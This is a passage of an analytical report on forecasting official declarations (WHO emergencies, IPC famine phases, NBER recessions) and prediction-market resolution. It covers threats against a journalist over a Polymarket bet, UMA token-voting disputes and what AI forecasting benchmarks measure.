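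Epidemiologists use the same equation, called the Rogan-Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper, to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the test detected 94.1% of infections and wrongly flagged about 3.1% of people without HIV. Correcting for both errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points. Much of that uncertainty came from the false-alarm rate, which was measured on only 32 uninfected people. Forecasters usually have even fewer cases, such as six recession announcements or ten outbreaks that reached a WHO committee.

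The equation gives no answer when h equals f, because a label that is equally likely with and without the event gives no information about whether the event happened. It can also give impossible probabilities, below 0 or above 1, when the assumed rates don't fit the price. Edwards and colleagues advise discarding such combinations of rates and trying a range of plausible rates when there are no validation data. For a 14-cent price, discarding the impossible combinations rules out any hit rate below 14%, if the price is an accurate forecast of the label.

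That condition can fail, since fees affect prices and traders also have to predict what the resolver will decide. On markets such as Polymarket, where token holders vote on disputed answers, *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that the price includes expectations about the vote, and that casual readers can't see this component.

*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a contract about Iran whose price fell almost to zero because traders agreed that an operation to rescue the crew of an F-15E didn't meet its terms. The contract resolved Yes. A standard statistical test classified the traders who had bought No as unskilled, although they were responding to public information about an ambiguous rule. According to the paper, no known method separates skill at predicting an event from skill at predicting how someone will interpret the criteria. Resolvers can also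 make random mistakes, which the section on AI benchmarks discusses.

### Why cautious bodies miss real events

A declaring body has to turn uncertain evidence into a yes or a no. Signal detection theory describes how to do this when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of a commuter who looks at the sky each morning and decides whether to drive or cycle. Driving on a rainy day is a hit, cycling into the rain is a miss, and driving on a dry day is a false alarm. If it rains on half of all days and both mistakes are equally bad, the commuter should drive whenever rain looks more likely than not.

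A commuter who hates getting wet should drive even when rain looks fairly unlikely, and will then drive on more dry days. Without a better forecast, reducing misses means accepting more false alarms. An official body that fears false alarms more than misses should instead wait for stronger evidence before making a declaration.

In the theory's simplest version, the evidence is a single number that is higher on average when the event has happened. The body issues the label when the number passes a bar, c. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the position of the bar that produces the best results on average. In this section's notation it is:

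c = [ln((1 − p)/p) + ln Q]/d′

Zero is midway between the average evidence when the event is happening and the average when it isn't. The distance between those averages, in standard deviations, is d′, so a larger d′ means the evidence distinguishes the two cases better. Q is how harmful a false alarm is compared with a miss. The threshold for a declaration is higher when the event is rarer or false alarms are more harmful relative to misses.

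The table shows what this means for an event with a 20% probability and evidence with a d′ of 2:

| Cost of a false alarm compared with a miss | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of the label | Chance of the event if there is a label | Chance of the event if there is no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 87% | 19% | 32% | 54% | 4% |
| Equal | 62% | 5% | 16% | 77% | 9% |
| Five times | 31% | 0.6% | 7% | 93% | 15% |

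The event and the quality of the evidence are the same in every row, but the chance of the label ranges from 7% to 32%. A label from a cautious body is strong evidence that the event has happened, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that it hasn't. A low market price on a cautious body's label is therefore not reassuring.

No declaring body works out its bar this way. The model assumes a single choice, whereas real committees weigh several kinds of evidence and can postpone a decision. Waiting improves the evidence but delays the label. *Decision support for the quickest detection of critical COVID-19 phases* treats this as a trade-off between how quickly a system detects a new wave of infections and how often it raises a false alarm. If each month's data add about the same amount of evidence, a body that demands twice as much evidence will take about twice as long. A high bar therefore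 lowers both parts of the hit rate. The NBER committee has chosen long delays in return for almost no false alarms.

Some direct evidence suggests that the IPC is cautious about classifying areas as in crisis. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (2025), a study led by the economist Hope Michelson, examined nearly 10,000 area assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. The IPC moves an area from Phase 2 to Phase 3, or Crisis, when at least 20% of its people are in Phase 3 or worse. If working groups applied that threshold neutrally, the number of assessments should change smoothly around it. Instead, assessments that put 15% of people in Phase 3 or worse were 46% more common than a smooth curve predicted, while those that put the share at 25% and 30% were 15% and 19% less common, respectively.

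The researchers also had the underlying survey data for 1,849 assessments. By averaging the hunger indicators in those surveys, they estimated that 293.1 million people were in Phase 3 or worse, compared with the IPC's 226.9 million, so the official figures may have missed one in five of these people. The undercount was larger where the indicators disagreed with each other. The IPC had asked for the evaluation, according to the University of Illinois' *Global measures consistently underestimate food insecurity*, and the aid officials the team interviewed had tended to suspect overcounting.

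An average of indicators can be wrong, and local analysts may have good reasons to discount some of them, but leaving out any one indicator didn't change the result. The team suggests that working groups may fear being accused of raising false alarms, though it couldn't observe their meetings. The study found no undercounting at Phase 4 and above, but its sample contained only one Phase 5 case, so it can't show whether the same caution applies to famine.

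The WHO may have raised its threshold for declaring emergencies after critics accused it of alarmism over influenza in 2009. Kekulé (2015), in *Learning from Ebola Virus*, argues that the West African Ebola outbreak met the legal definition of a PHEIC in March 2014, five months before the WHO declared one. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* also links the WHO's hesitation to its overreaction in 2009.

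Poor evidence also explains part of the delay. Kekulé reports that a US company tested more than 160 samples in Sierra Leone and found no Ebola, and that the WHO repeated the government's claim that the country was free of it. Earlier outbreaks had died out within two or three months, so officials had some reason to expect the same of this one. In the theory's terms, the WHO may have had a high bar, a low d′ or both. The distinction matters to forecasters because better testing would shorten later delays only if weak evidence was the problem.

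### Whether an event happens and when

A market with several deadlines for the same question makes it possible to separate the two parts of a forecast. A study from October 2026 does this for geopolitical events on Polymarket. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, call a set of contracts that ask one question under different deadlines a deadline ladder. They write the probability that the event happens by date d as:

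F(d) = π·G(d)

π is the probability that the event happens by the last deadline, and G(d) is the probability that, if it does, it happens by d. The split of the hit rate has the same form, except that the hit rate refers to the label instead of the event.

The United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026. A week earlier, the contract for a strike by that date cost 20 cents, and those for 31 March and 31 December cost 63 and 75 cents. So π was 0.75, and G for 28 February was 0.20/0.75, or 0.27. Traders expected a strike that year but thought it would probably come after 28 February.

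Fan and colleagues measured how much prices revealed about each part using the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the score splits exactly into one term for each part. For the Iran forecast, the total is log₂(0.20) = −2.32, made up of −0.42 for whether and −1.91 for when, so most of the error was about the date.

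The dataset covers 1.24 billion trades in 2.37 million markets up to September 2026. It includes 338 ladders built from 1,551 contracts, and 282 of the ladders had enough recent prices to score. On an average day, prices gave 0.25 bits of information about whether an event would happen, compared with a forecast based on how often such events occur. They gave only 0.04 bits about when, compared with a forecast that spread the same probability evenly over the remaining days. About one eighth of the information in prices was about timing.

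The team also looked at 208 unscheduled events that happened, such as strikes and ceasefires, and dated each by the first online report that met the contract's rules. One day before that report, the main contract was priced at 50 cents or more for 56% of the events that already had a market. For 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates traders knew in advance, the figure was 100%. The median price a day ahead was 97 cents for talks and meetings but 32 cents for both strikes and ceasefires.

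Prices improved on the evenly spread forecast by 9%, but the interval runs from −7% to 26%, so they may have carried no timing information. The study also left out events that depended on statements, so it doesn't show how well traders predict a declaring body's delay. It does suggest that questions about a scheduled review, such as whether the WHO will end an existing PHEIC at its next committee meeting, are easier than questions about whether it will declare a new one.

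The same split works for the hantavirus prices from early June, though they came from different exchanges. A PHEIC in 2026 was trading at 7% on Kalshi, and one by 30 June was trading at 1.7% on Polymarket. Together, these prices imply that a PHEIC declared in 2026 had a 24% chance of coming by 30 June. Someone who saw only the 1.7% could not have told whether traders thought a PHEIC was unlikely all year or only unlikely by 30 June.

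Fan and colleagues also tested ladders as warnings of an event within seven days. Treating a price of 50 cents or more on the next suitable contract as a warning caught 43.5% of events, but only 24.1% of the warnings were right. The contract's price was too high for this purpose because its deadline was often more than a week away. Estimating the seven-day probability from the whole ladder caught only 18.8% of events, but 44.5% of the warnings were right, and the Brier score fell from 0.062 for the single contract to 0.033.

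### When the label is what matters

For some people the declaration is the right thing to forecast, because money or legal duties depend on it. Florida's insurance law (Florida Senate, *2025 Florida Statutes*, 2025) defines a hurricane as a storm system that the National Hurricane Center has declared to be one. Under that law, the hurricane begins in Florida when the Center issues a hurricane warning for any part of the state, and ends 72 hours after the last watch or warning ends. Many homeowners have a separate deductible for hurricane damage, so an insurer estimating its costs under those policies has to forecast the Center's decisions as well as the storm's winds.

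In 2009, some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect when the WHO declared phase 6, so they had a similar reason to forecast its announcement. According to Kekulé, a PHEIC also puts political pressure on affected countries to cooperate and on others to pay.

Aid can follow labels too. Kim (2026) linked financial records of aid to particular regions and compared places before and after the IPC raised them to Phase 4, or Emergency. Funding rose in response to the new classification, but showed no similar immediate response to conflict, rising food prices or severe drought. An aid agency planning its budget would therefore learn something from a forecast of the classification that it couldn't learn from a rainfall forecast. The effect may not extend to famine labels, since the Feinstein International Center found no consistent rise in funding after them. Kim also found that the extra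 money was far less than the crises required.

A family deciding whether to leave a district has little use for the date of a famine classification, because the food will run out at the same time regardless. An employer deciding whether to hire needs to know if sales will fall, and the NBER's announcement will probably come too late to help. Both need p, which they can get from a forecast of a declaration only by estimating h and f themselves.

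## How do bets put pressure on the people whose words settle them?

The formula in the previous section treats the hit rate and the false-alarm rate as fixed, but they may change when people bet on the label. Most bettors can't influence a war or an epidemic, but they may be able to influence a reporter, an analyst or a voter whose words settle the contract.

### The missile near Beit Shemesh

On 10 March 2026, during the war with Iran, an explosion shook Beit Shemesh, a city near Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, used information from rescue services and footage of the blast to report that a missile had hit open ground and hurt nobody. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes what followed his report.

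Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. A drone, missile or air strike on Israeli soil counted as Yes, but missiles and drones that Israel intercepted did not, "regardless of whether they land on Israeli territory or cause damage". The answer was therefore Yes if a warhead had exploded in the forest and No if the blast came from the debris of an interception.

The Israeli military's daily report mentioned no missile strikes, so some bettors argued that Fabian had mistaken debris for a missile. No also won if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours, according to The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026). Fabian's short report was therefore important evidence for Yes.

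Strangers began emailing Fabian to ask for a correction. One circulated a forged reply in which Fabian appeared to agree that Israel had intercepted the missile. A journalist at another outlet passed on the same request from an acquaintance. The acquaintance later admitted to having bet on Polymarket and offered the journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian.

Just after midnight on 15 March, a man calling himself Haim started sending threats over WhatsApp. He wrote that if Fabian made his group lose $900,000, they would spend at least as much "to finish you". He described Fabian's neighbourhood and family, counted down the minutes to a deadline, and offered him money to change the story.

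Fabian told the Post that he had considered making the change, because the detail hardly mattered to most readers, but decided that bettors would then keep making other demands. He left the report as it was, went to the police and published his account. He remained confident that the blast came from a warhead, given its size and what the military had told him.

Polymarket condemned the threats, banned the accounts involved and said it would pass their details to the authorities. It did not answer when Fabian's newspaper asked whether it could prevent such threats or knew of earlier ones.

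Fabian put the money involved at more than $14 million, Parameter (2026) at $17 million, and other reports at up to $23 million. These totals count a share each time someone trades it, so they can be much larger than the amount people stood to lose. The Post found that about $200,000 was at stake when 10 March ended, and that bettors wagered another $7 million while the dispute continued. Most of the money therefore came in after the explosion, when people were betting on how Polymarket's voters would rule.

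### When does pressure pay?

A bettor profits on average from pressuring someone if:

S × Δ > C + q × F

S is how much more the bettor receives if the label decision favors them than if it doesn't. Δ is how much the pressure raises the chance of that decision. C is the cost of the attempt, q is the chance of being caught, and F is the penalty, expressed in money.

Suppose Haim really had $900,000 at stake, faced a 5% chance of being caught, and would have paid $500,000 to avoid the punishment. If sending messages costs almost nothing, the expected cost of the threats is about $25,000. They would be worthwhile to him if they raised the chance of No by more than 2.8 percentage points. Banning his account would add little to the penalty if he could open another.

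A bettor can also build up a position in order to profit from pressuring the person whose words settle the bet. Polyguana's *Will Iran strike Israel on March 10?* (2026) shows Yes at 99.75% during the dispute, so a No share cost about a quarter of a cent. At that price, $1,000 would buy 400,000 shares, and raising the chance of No by one percentage point would add $4,000 to their expected value, though an order that large would push the price up. Bribes can also be cheap, since a bettor who promises a share of the winnings pays nothing if the attempt fails.

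### A map, a thermometer and a speech

In November 2025 Polymarket traders bet on whether Russia would capture an intersection in the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by 15 November. The result depended on a map of the war from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. According to the contract text on Struct, any red shading on the intersection was enough for a Yes, even if Russia later lost control of it.

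404 Media reported that the map showed a Russian advance there just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, that the contract then resolved, and that the advance later disappeared from the map. In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), ISW confirmed that someone had made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" and apologised. It dated the edit to the night of 15–16 November in US Eastern Time, more than half a day after the time 404 Media gave, so the two accounts conflict. Responsible Statecraft pointed out that ISW's statement did not mention betting.

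Ukrainian News reported that bettors had put $1.3 million on the contract and that some could have made a profit of 33,000%. It also reported that, the day after ISW issued its statement, ISW removed the name of an employee who worked on the maps. None of this proves that the person who edited the map had placed a bet or taken a bribe.

Another group of map-makers, Ukraine's DeepState, has accused Polymarket of using its battlefield data for gambling. Meduza (2025) counted nearly 100 active contracts on the war by mid-November 2025, with almost $100 million at stake.

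In April 2026, someone may have tampered with a thermometer to win bets on the temperature in Paris. Instruments at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded sudden evening jumps in temperature on 6 and 15 April, and new Polymarket accounts won large bets on the city's weather on both days. Betting on those days was more than double the usual volume for Paris temperature contracts that month, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The French weather agency, Météo-France, told DL News that it had filed a complaint about tampering, based on "physical findings" at one instrument and its sensor data. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that the police had opened an investigation. The complaint is good evidence of tampering, but it doesn't establish who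 did it.

Measurement questions are therefore vulnerable too, especially if they depend on a reading at a single moment. *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (Heid, 2026) describes a similar problem with bitcoin prices. The researchers proposed settling contracts on prices over a longer period, so that briefly pushing the price would have less effect.

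Some bettors control the event they bet on. US authorities investigated George Santos, a former congressman, over Kalshi trades on whether he would attend the State of the Union address in February 2026. He appears to have profited by misleading the public about his plans, according to Allyn (2026) in *I wrote about George Santos. Then he made a violent threat*. Santos then threatened Allyn for reporting on the investigation.

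### Whose words are easiest to change?

A single reporter is easy to pressure. Bettors can find contact details online, and newspapers correct small errors every day, so a false correction would attract little attention. Other evidence helps protect against this, because changing Fabian's article would not have removed the video of the explosion, and the resolver could still have looked at both.

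The WHO Director-General also makes the final decision alone, but has to publish reasons, and staff, an expert committee and affected governments are watching. Anyone who bribed or threatened the head of a UN agency would run a far larger risk of punishment.

Changing a committee's decision usually requires influencing several members. If an attacker needs five votes from nine members who would all otherwise vote the other way, and each approach has an independent 10% chance of success, the attacker succeeds less than 0.1% of the time. If each member has a 50% chance of reporting the approach, at least one of the nine will almost certainly do so. A divided committee, like the WHO's on COVID-19 in January 2020, is much easier to influence because one or two votes may be enough.

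Token votes remove much of this protection. An attacker who can buy the votes doesn't need to persuade anyone, and most of the voters are anonymous. Judged on the attack condition alone, this is the weakest of the four arrangements unless buying enough tokens costs more than the bet is worth.

### How token holders settle a dispute

Polymarket's dispute system, UMA, has six steps, which *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), The Defiant and *Strange Judges* describe between them:

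1. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond, which is money they can lose if the answer is wrong.
2. Other people have between two hours and two days to challenge it. If nobody does, the answer stands.
3. A first challenge resets the question, and someone proposes an answer again.
4. A second challenge sends the question to UMA's token holders, who argue about it on the chat platform Discord.
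5. The token holders vote in secret and then reveal their votes, which takes 48 to 96 hours. A vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it, and UMA takes tokens from people who vote with the minority.
6. The winning answer settles the contract.

Few questions get beyond the second step. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed Polymarket's records and found 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposals, about 1%. Many disputes are routine. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, found that more than half of the challenges they studied arose because someone proposed an answer too early.

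Disputes are nevertheless common among contracts with a lot of money on them. In April 2026 UMA votes settled 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading, up from 79 six months earlier, according to Outlook Money. Traders keep betting during disputes. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) found 2,347 markets with trades within 24 hours of a dispute, and the median time to the first trade was an hour.

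The rules can also change while people hold shares. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications from market creators. Of those that could be matched to a request for an answer, 83% came after the request was made but before anyone had proposed an answer.

### Votes that traders disputed

In March 2025 Polymarket had a contract with about $7 million in trading on whether Ukraine would agree to a US minerals deal before April. Someone proposed resolving it as Yes although there was no qualifying agreement, others challenged the proposal, and holders of the UMA token voted to confirm it. Traders blamed one large holder, who by their count had cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the resolution was premature but defended the voting process, according to *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025).

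A quarter of the votes can't decide a question alone, so other voters must have agreed or gone along. UMA's penalty gives them a reason to go along, because it falls on whoever votes with the minority, even if the minority is right. Someone who thinks a large holder will vote Yes is safer voting Yes too. One person told DL News that arguments have to come while voters are deciding, and that later objections are "too late".

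A contract with more than $200 million in trading asked whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and people disagreed about whether this was a suit. UMA token holders settled on No. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that traders complained about centralised control and subjective judgement, while UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied manipulation.

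One trader interviewed in *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds* admitted betting on how UMA would rule rather than on the facts. Anyone forecasting a declaration question has the same incentive.

In June 2026, a contract with $177 million in trading led to a dispute over the words "permanent peace deal". The United States and Iran announced a memorandum of understanding on 14 June that referred to a permanent end to military operations but left a final agreement to 60 days of talks. UMA's voters chose Yes, but critics said that nobody formally signed the memorandum until 17 June, two days after the contract's deadline. According to CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?*, a losing bettor, Omer Agniyahu, calculated that seven holders had 50.3% of the voting power and had all voted Yes.

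That concentration probably didn't decide the result. The Block reported in *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* that more than 99% of the voting power was behind Yes while the vote was still open, so Yes would have won without the seven. But smaller voters had a reason to follow the large ones, so the near-unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks.

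### Judges with bets

A Wall Street Journal analysis from May 2026 linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the result, and the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*.

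Barron's (2026) looked at a random sample of 50 contracts that UMA votes had settled over four months. In 36 of them (72%), some voters also had bets on the contract, and all of those voters voted in line with their bets. The Journal's figure was one in five. The difference may come from the period, the sample or how each newspaper linked wallets to accounts.

A matching vote doesn't prove dishonesty, because someone who sincerely believes the answer is Yes will both bet and vote that way. But none of these voters voted against their own bets, so the data provide no evidence that any of them would put accuracy ahead of their own money. Polymarket told Barron's that voters are deterred from voting against the truth because they have to stake tokens and lose some for incorrect votes. But the vote determines what counts as incorrect, so the penalty offers little protection if a group with bets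 controls the majority.

Liu and colleagues propose making a false ruling unprofitable by requiring voters to put enough money at risk. If an attacker would gain π from a false ruling and needs a fraction α of the votes to force it, voters must together risk at least π/α. With $10 million to gain and half the votes needed, the minimum is $20 million, so any group able to force a false ruling would have at least $10 million to lose. In a simulation using past Polymarket disputes, 99% of the markets that met this requirement needed rewards of no more than about $120 to attract enough voters, under the study's baseline costs.

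The proof assumes that someone appeals every false ruling and that a trusted reviewer recognises it as false. This in effect sets q to 1 in the attack condition. The proof also assumes that each question has a clear correct answer, but people disagreed about the answers to the suit and peace deal questions. The design would help most in cases like the Ukraine contract, where the public evidence was clear.

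Wen and colleagues offer some evidence that most disputed rulings are reasonable. The best of five AI models, using only information from before the vote, agreed with the token holders on 232 of 259 disputed markets. Both could be wrong, but given this much agreement, it would be surprising if bettors had regularly forced rulings that went against the public evidence.

Kalshi settles its own contracts instead of using token votes, so complaints go to the company. The Post reported that users objected in March 2026 when Kalshi declined to pay out on bets that Iran's Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would be ousted. Kalshi cited its policy against bets on a person's death.

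### Trading on a label before its release

People who know a label before the public does, such as famine analysts and members of WHO committees, can profit by betting on it without changing it. Once they bet, they also have a reason to influence the wording or date of the announcement.

Kalshi's contract terms bar trading by employees of the source agency, the organisation whose data or announcement settles the contract. Polymarket's guidelines prohibit trades on nonpublic information and on events that the trader can affect, according to Fortune (2026). The platforms need to know who their users are to enforce these bans, and an employee can still pass information to a friend.

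The main US rules are older than the current boom in prediction markets. Since 2010, federal law has barred government employees from using nonpublic government information to trade futures and swaps. A broader anti-fraud rule from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, covers people who trade on information they had a duty to keep confidential. The NBER is a private body, so the ban wouldn't apply to members of its committee, but the anti-fraud rule might.

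Prosecutors have charged a soldier with turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Tupikova, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, 2026). They have also charged a Google engineer over more than $1 million in winnings from bets on what people were searching for (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information*, 2026). In September, the engineer's lawyers asked a court to dismiss the case, and his defence appears to be that he was just gambling (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026). Whether the bets count as gambling matters because the CFTC's rules cover futures and swaps, and several states dispute whether event contracts belong under federal regulation.

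Senator Chris Murphy and Representative Greg Casar introduced the BETS OFF Act in March 2026 to restrict bets on sensitive government operations. A ban on betting by insiders would not have helped Fabian, because the people threatening him had no inside information.

### Pandemic bonds and default swaps

Financial contracts depended on official labels and figures before Polymarket. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds. Investors received high interest, but if an outbreak met certain conditions, they would lose some or all of their money and the Bank would send it to poor countries. The conditions used figures from WHO reports, including deaths, the number of countries affected and the growth in cases. A private firm checked whether an outbreak met the conditions.

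In early 2020 some people suspected that the WHO was avoiding the word "pandemic" to protect investors in the World Bank's pandemic bonds. Payment didn't depend on that word or on the WHO declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), so avoiding the word would not have saved investors any money. COVID-19 met the payment conditions at the end of March, after a mandatory 12-week wait, and the bond scheme paid about $196 million. The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people without triggering the bonds, because they required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The conditions made a false announcement less useful, but they also excluded a disaster the bonds were meant to cover.

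Credit default swaps pay out if a borrower defaults. Since 2009, committees set up by the industry's trade association have decided whether a "credit event" has occurred. Each has 15 voting members, ten from banks that deal in swaps and five from investment firms, so many members may have money on the answer, like UMA's voters. But the committees publish each firm's vote, and if fewer than 12 members agree, outside reviewers decide.

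On 1 March 2012 the European committee ruled unanimously that Greece's debt restructuring was not yet a credit event. Eight days later, after Greece forced reluctant bondholders to accept losses, the committee ruled unanimously that a credit event had occurred. Critics had suspected the banks of protecting themselves, but the committee changed its ruling only after the facts had changed.

Traders have also tried to create the event itself. In 2018 Hovnanian, a US homebuilder, skipped an interest payment on bonds that its own subsidiary owned. The missed payment was part of a financing deal with GSO, an investment firm whose swaps would pay out if Hovnanian defaulted. The CFTC warned that such deals could amount to market manipulation, and the dispute ended in a settlement.

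### What happens when a measure carries money

Campbell's law, from the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort what it is supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, during a crackdown on crime in Washington, DC, police recorded thefts as worth less than $50 to keep them out of the serious-crime figures. Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control.

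Both laws are about official targets, but the reasoning also applies to bets. A short news report was a reliable sign of a missile strike partly because nobody gained from faking the report. A forecaster who estimates hit rates and false-alarm rates from years without large bets may therefore be too confident about a year with large bets. The laws don't show how large the effect will be.

There is no public evidence that bettors have changed a ruling by the IPC, the NBER committee or the WHO. The closest cases involve a map, a thermometer and votes on how to settle contracts, and the motive in the first two is unproven. Bettors may still have influenced a ruling, since successful pressure would usually stay secret. Fabian's case is known only because he refused and wrote about it.

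Bets also seem to be a minor source of pressure on these bodies so far. Total trading on the June hantavirus contract was tiny compared with what a country can lose in trade and travel after an emergency declaration. A contract with hundreds of millions of dollars on it, like those on the Iran deal, would give bettors a much stronger reason to pressure the officials whose words settle it.

| | IPC | NBER committee | WHO |
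|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the deciders? | Governments, UN agencies and aid groups supply the working group; the IPC convenes independent reviewers | The NBER's president | Member states elect the Director-General, who chooses the Emergency Committee |
| Who supplies the data? | Aid agencies, health services and governments, often in war zones | Mainly US government statistical agencies | Mainly affected governments and their laboratories |
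| Who gains or loses? | Governments facing blame, aid agencies seeking funds, people in need | Politicians in office and their opponents, traders in recession contracts | Countries facing travel and trade losses, drug companies, countries needing help |
| Can they reverse a ruling? | They can reconsider one, but reaffirmed the Gaza finding | They would correct a mistaken date, but haven't changed one since 1978 | The Director-General can end an emergency, but that doesn't undo the original determination |

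## What do AI forecasting benchmarks measure when the answers are official acts?

An AI forecasting benchmark asks models for probabilities on questions whose answers they could not have seen in training, then scores the probabilities once the questions resolve. Many of the answers record official acts, such as a drug approval, an indictment or a famine classification. The score on these questions depends partly on how well the model predicts what officials will do, although people usually read a good score as a sign that the model understands where the world is heading.

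### Where the questions and answers come from

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which issues rounds of 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which templates generate from public databases of economic statistics, share prices, armed conflicts and Wikipedia pages. These are all measurement questions, and a typical one asks whether a company's share price will be higher on a given date than it is now. The other half are market questions, which come from Polymarket, Metaculus, the play-money site Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and can be about anything, including declarations.

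A dataset question can have several answers because it can resolve on several dates. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used 200 market questions, which had 200 answers, and 200 dataset questions, which had 591. ForecastBench's overall score weights the two types equally, so the extra answers don't give dataset questions more influence on the score.

ForecastBench also shows forecasters the price of each market question from ten days before their forecasts are due. On a declaration question, that price already reflects what traders expect the declaring body to do. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the price itself, and that none was demonstrably better after allowing for the number of comparisons. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on an index where always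 answering 50% scores 50 and copying the price scores 70.9. A good score on market questions may therefore depend heavily on what traders know about institutions.

Metaculus' *FutureEval* combines a leaderboard of AI models, tournaments for bots and a comparison with human professionals. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by 15 March. The comparison with professionals left out annulled questions.

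Other benchmarks reuse contracts from prediction markets. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, which contains 1,531 questions from Kalshi. Nel tested five models on 300 questions that closed after 1 October 2025, of which 40% resolved Yes. Only Claude Opus 4.5 scored better than a constant forecast of 40%.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, tested 12 models on a set built from 1,568 Polymarket events, and all 12 forecast less accurately than the market's prices. They removed events on which traders were already nearly certain of the eventual outcome, and events whose prices barely moved. That makes the test harder, but it probably also removes many cases where the right forecast was that an institution would do nothing. The hantavirus contract, whose price fell from 9% to under 2%, might have been removed.

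In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents both write and resolve the questions. The researchers work at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research and forecasting tools.

| Benchmark | Source of the questions | What settles the answers |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, dataset half | Templates applied to public databases | Later figures from the same databases |
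| ForecastBench, market half | Four forecasting and trading sites | Each site's own resolution |
| FutureEval | Metaculus | Metaculus administrators |
| KalshiBench | Kalshi contracts | Kalshi |
| Forecast-Dojo | Polymarket events | Polymarket's process, including UMA votes |
| FutureSearch's set | AI agents working from news and company forecasts | Three AI agents, and a fourth if they disagree |

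### AI against professional forecasters

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest comparison, which was close to a tie. In summer 2026, the ten Metaculus professionals, working as a team, beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

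ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It also reported that a system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI to pass them on market questions. The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

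These overall scores don't show whether either side's mistakes came from misjudging events or institutions. The spring FutureEval results give a hint. The bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numeric questions, which resolve on measurements, and lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions, which can depend on an official act. But there were only 21 numeric and 63 yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus advises against reading much into the difference.

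The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions test forecasters on a single type of official act. According to Dominus, the Financial Times found in July 2026 that an AI system forecast these decisions about as well as the market, and took this as a sign that AI could not spot the market's mistakes. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a case where superforecasters barely changed their forecasts because the Fed had given no signal, and were right. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison. The Fed publishes its meeting dates in advance, so the test is weak evidence about bodies that choose when to act.

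### The FutureSearch questions

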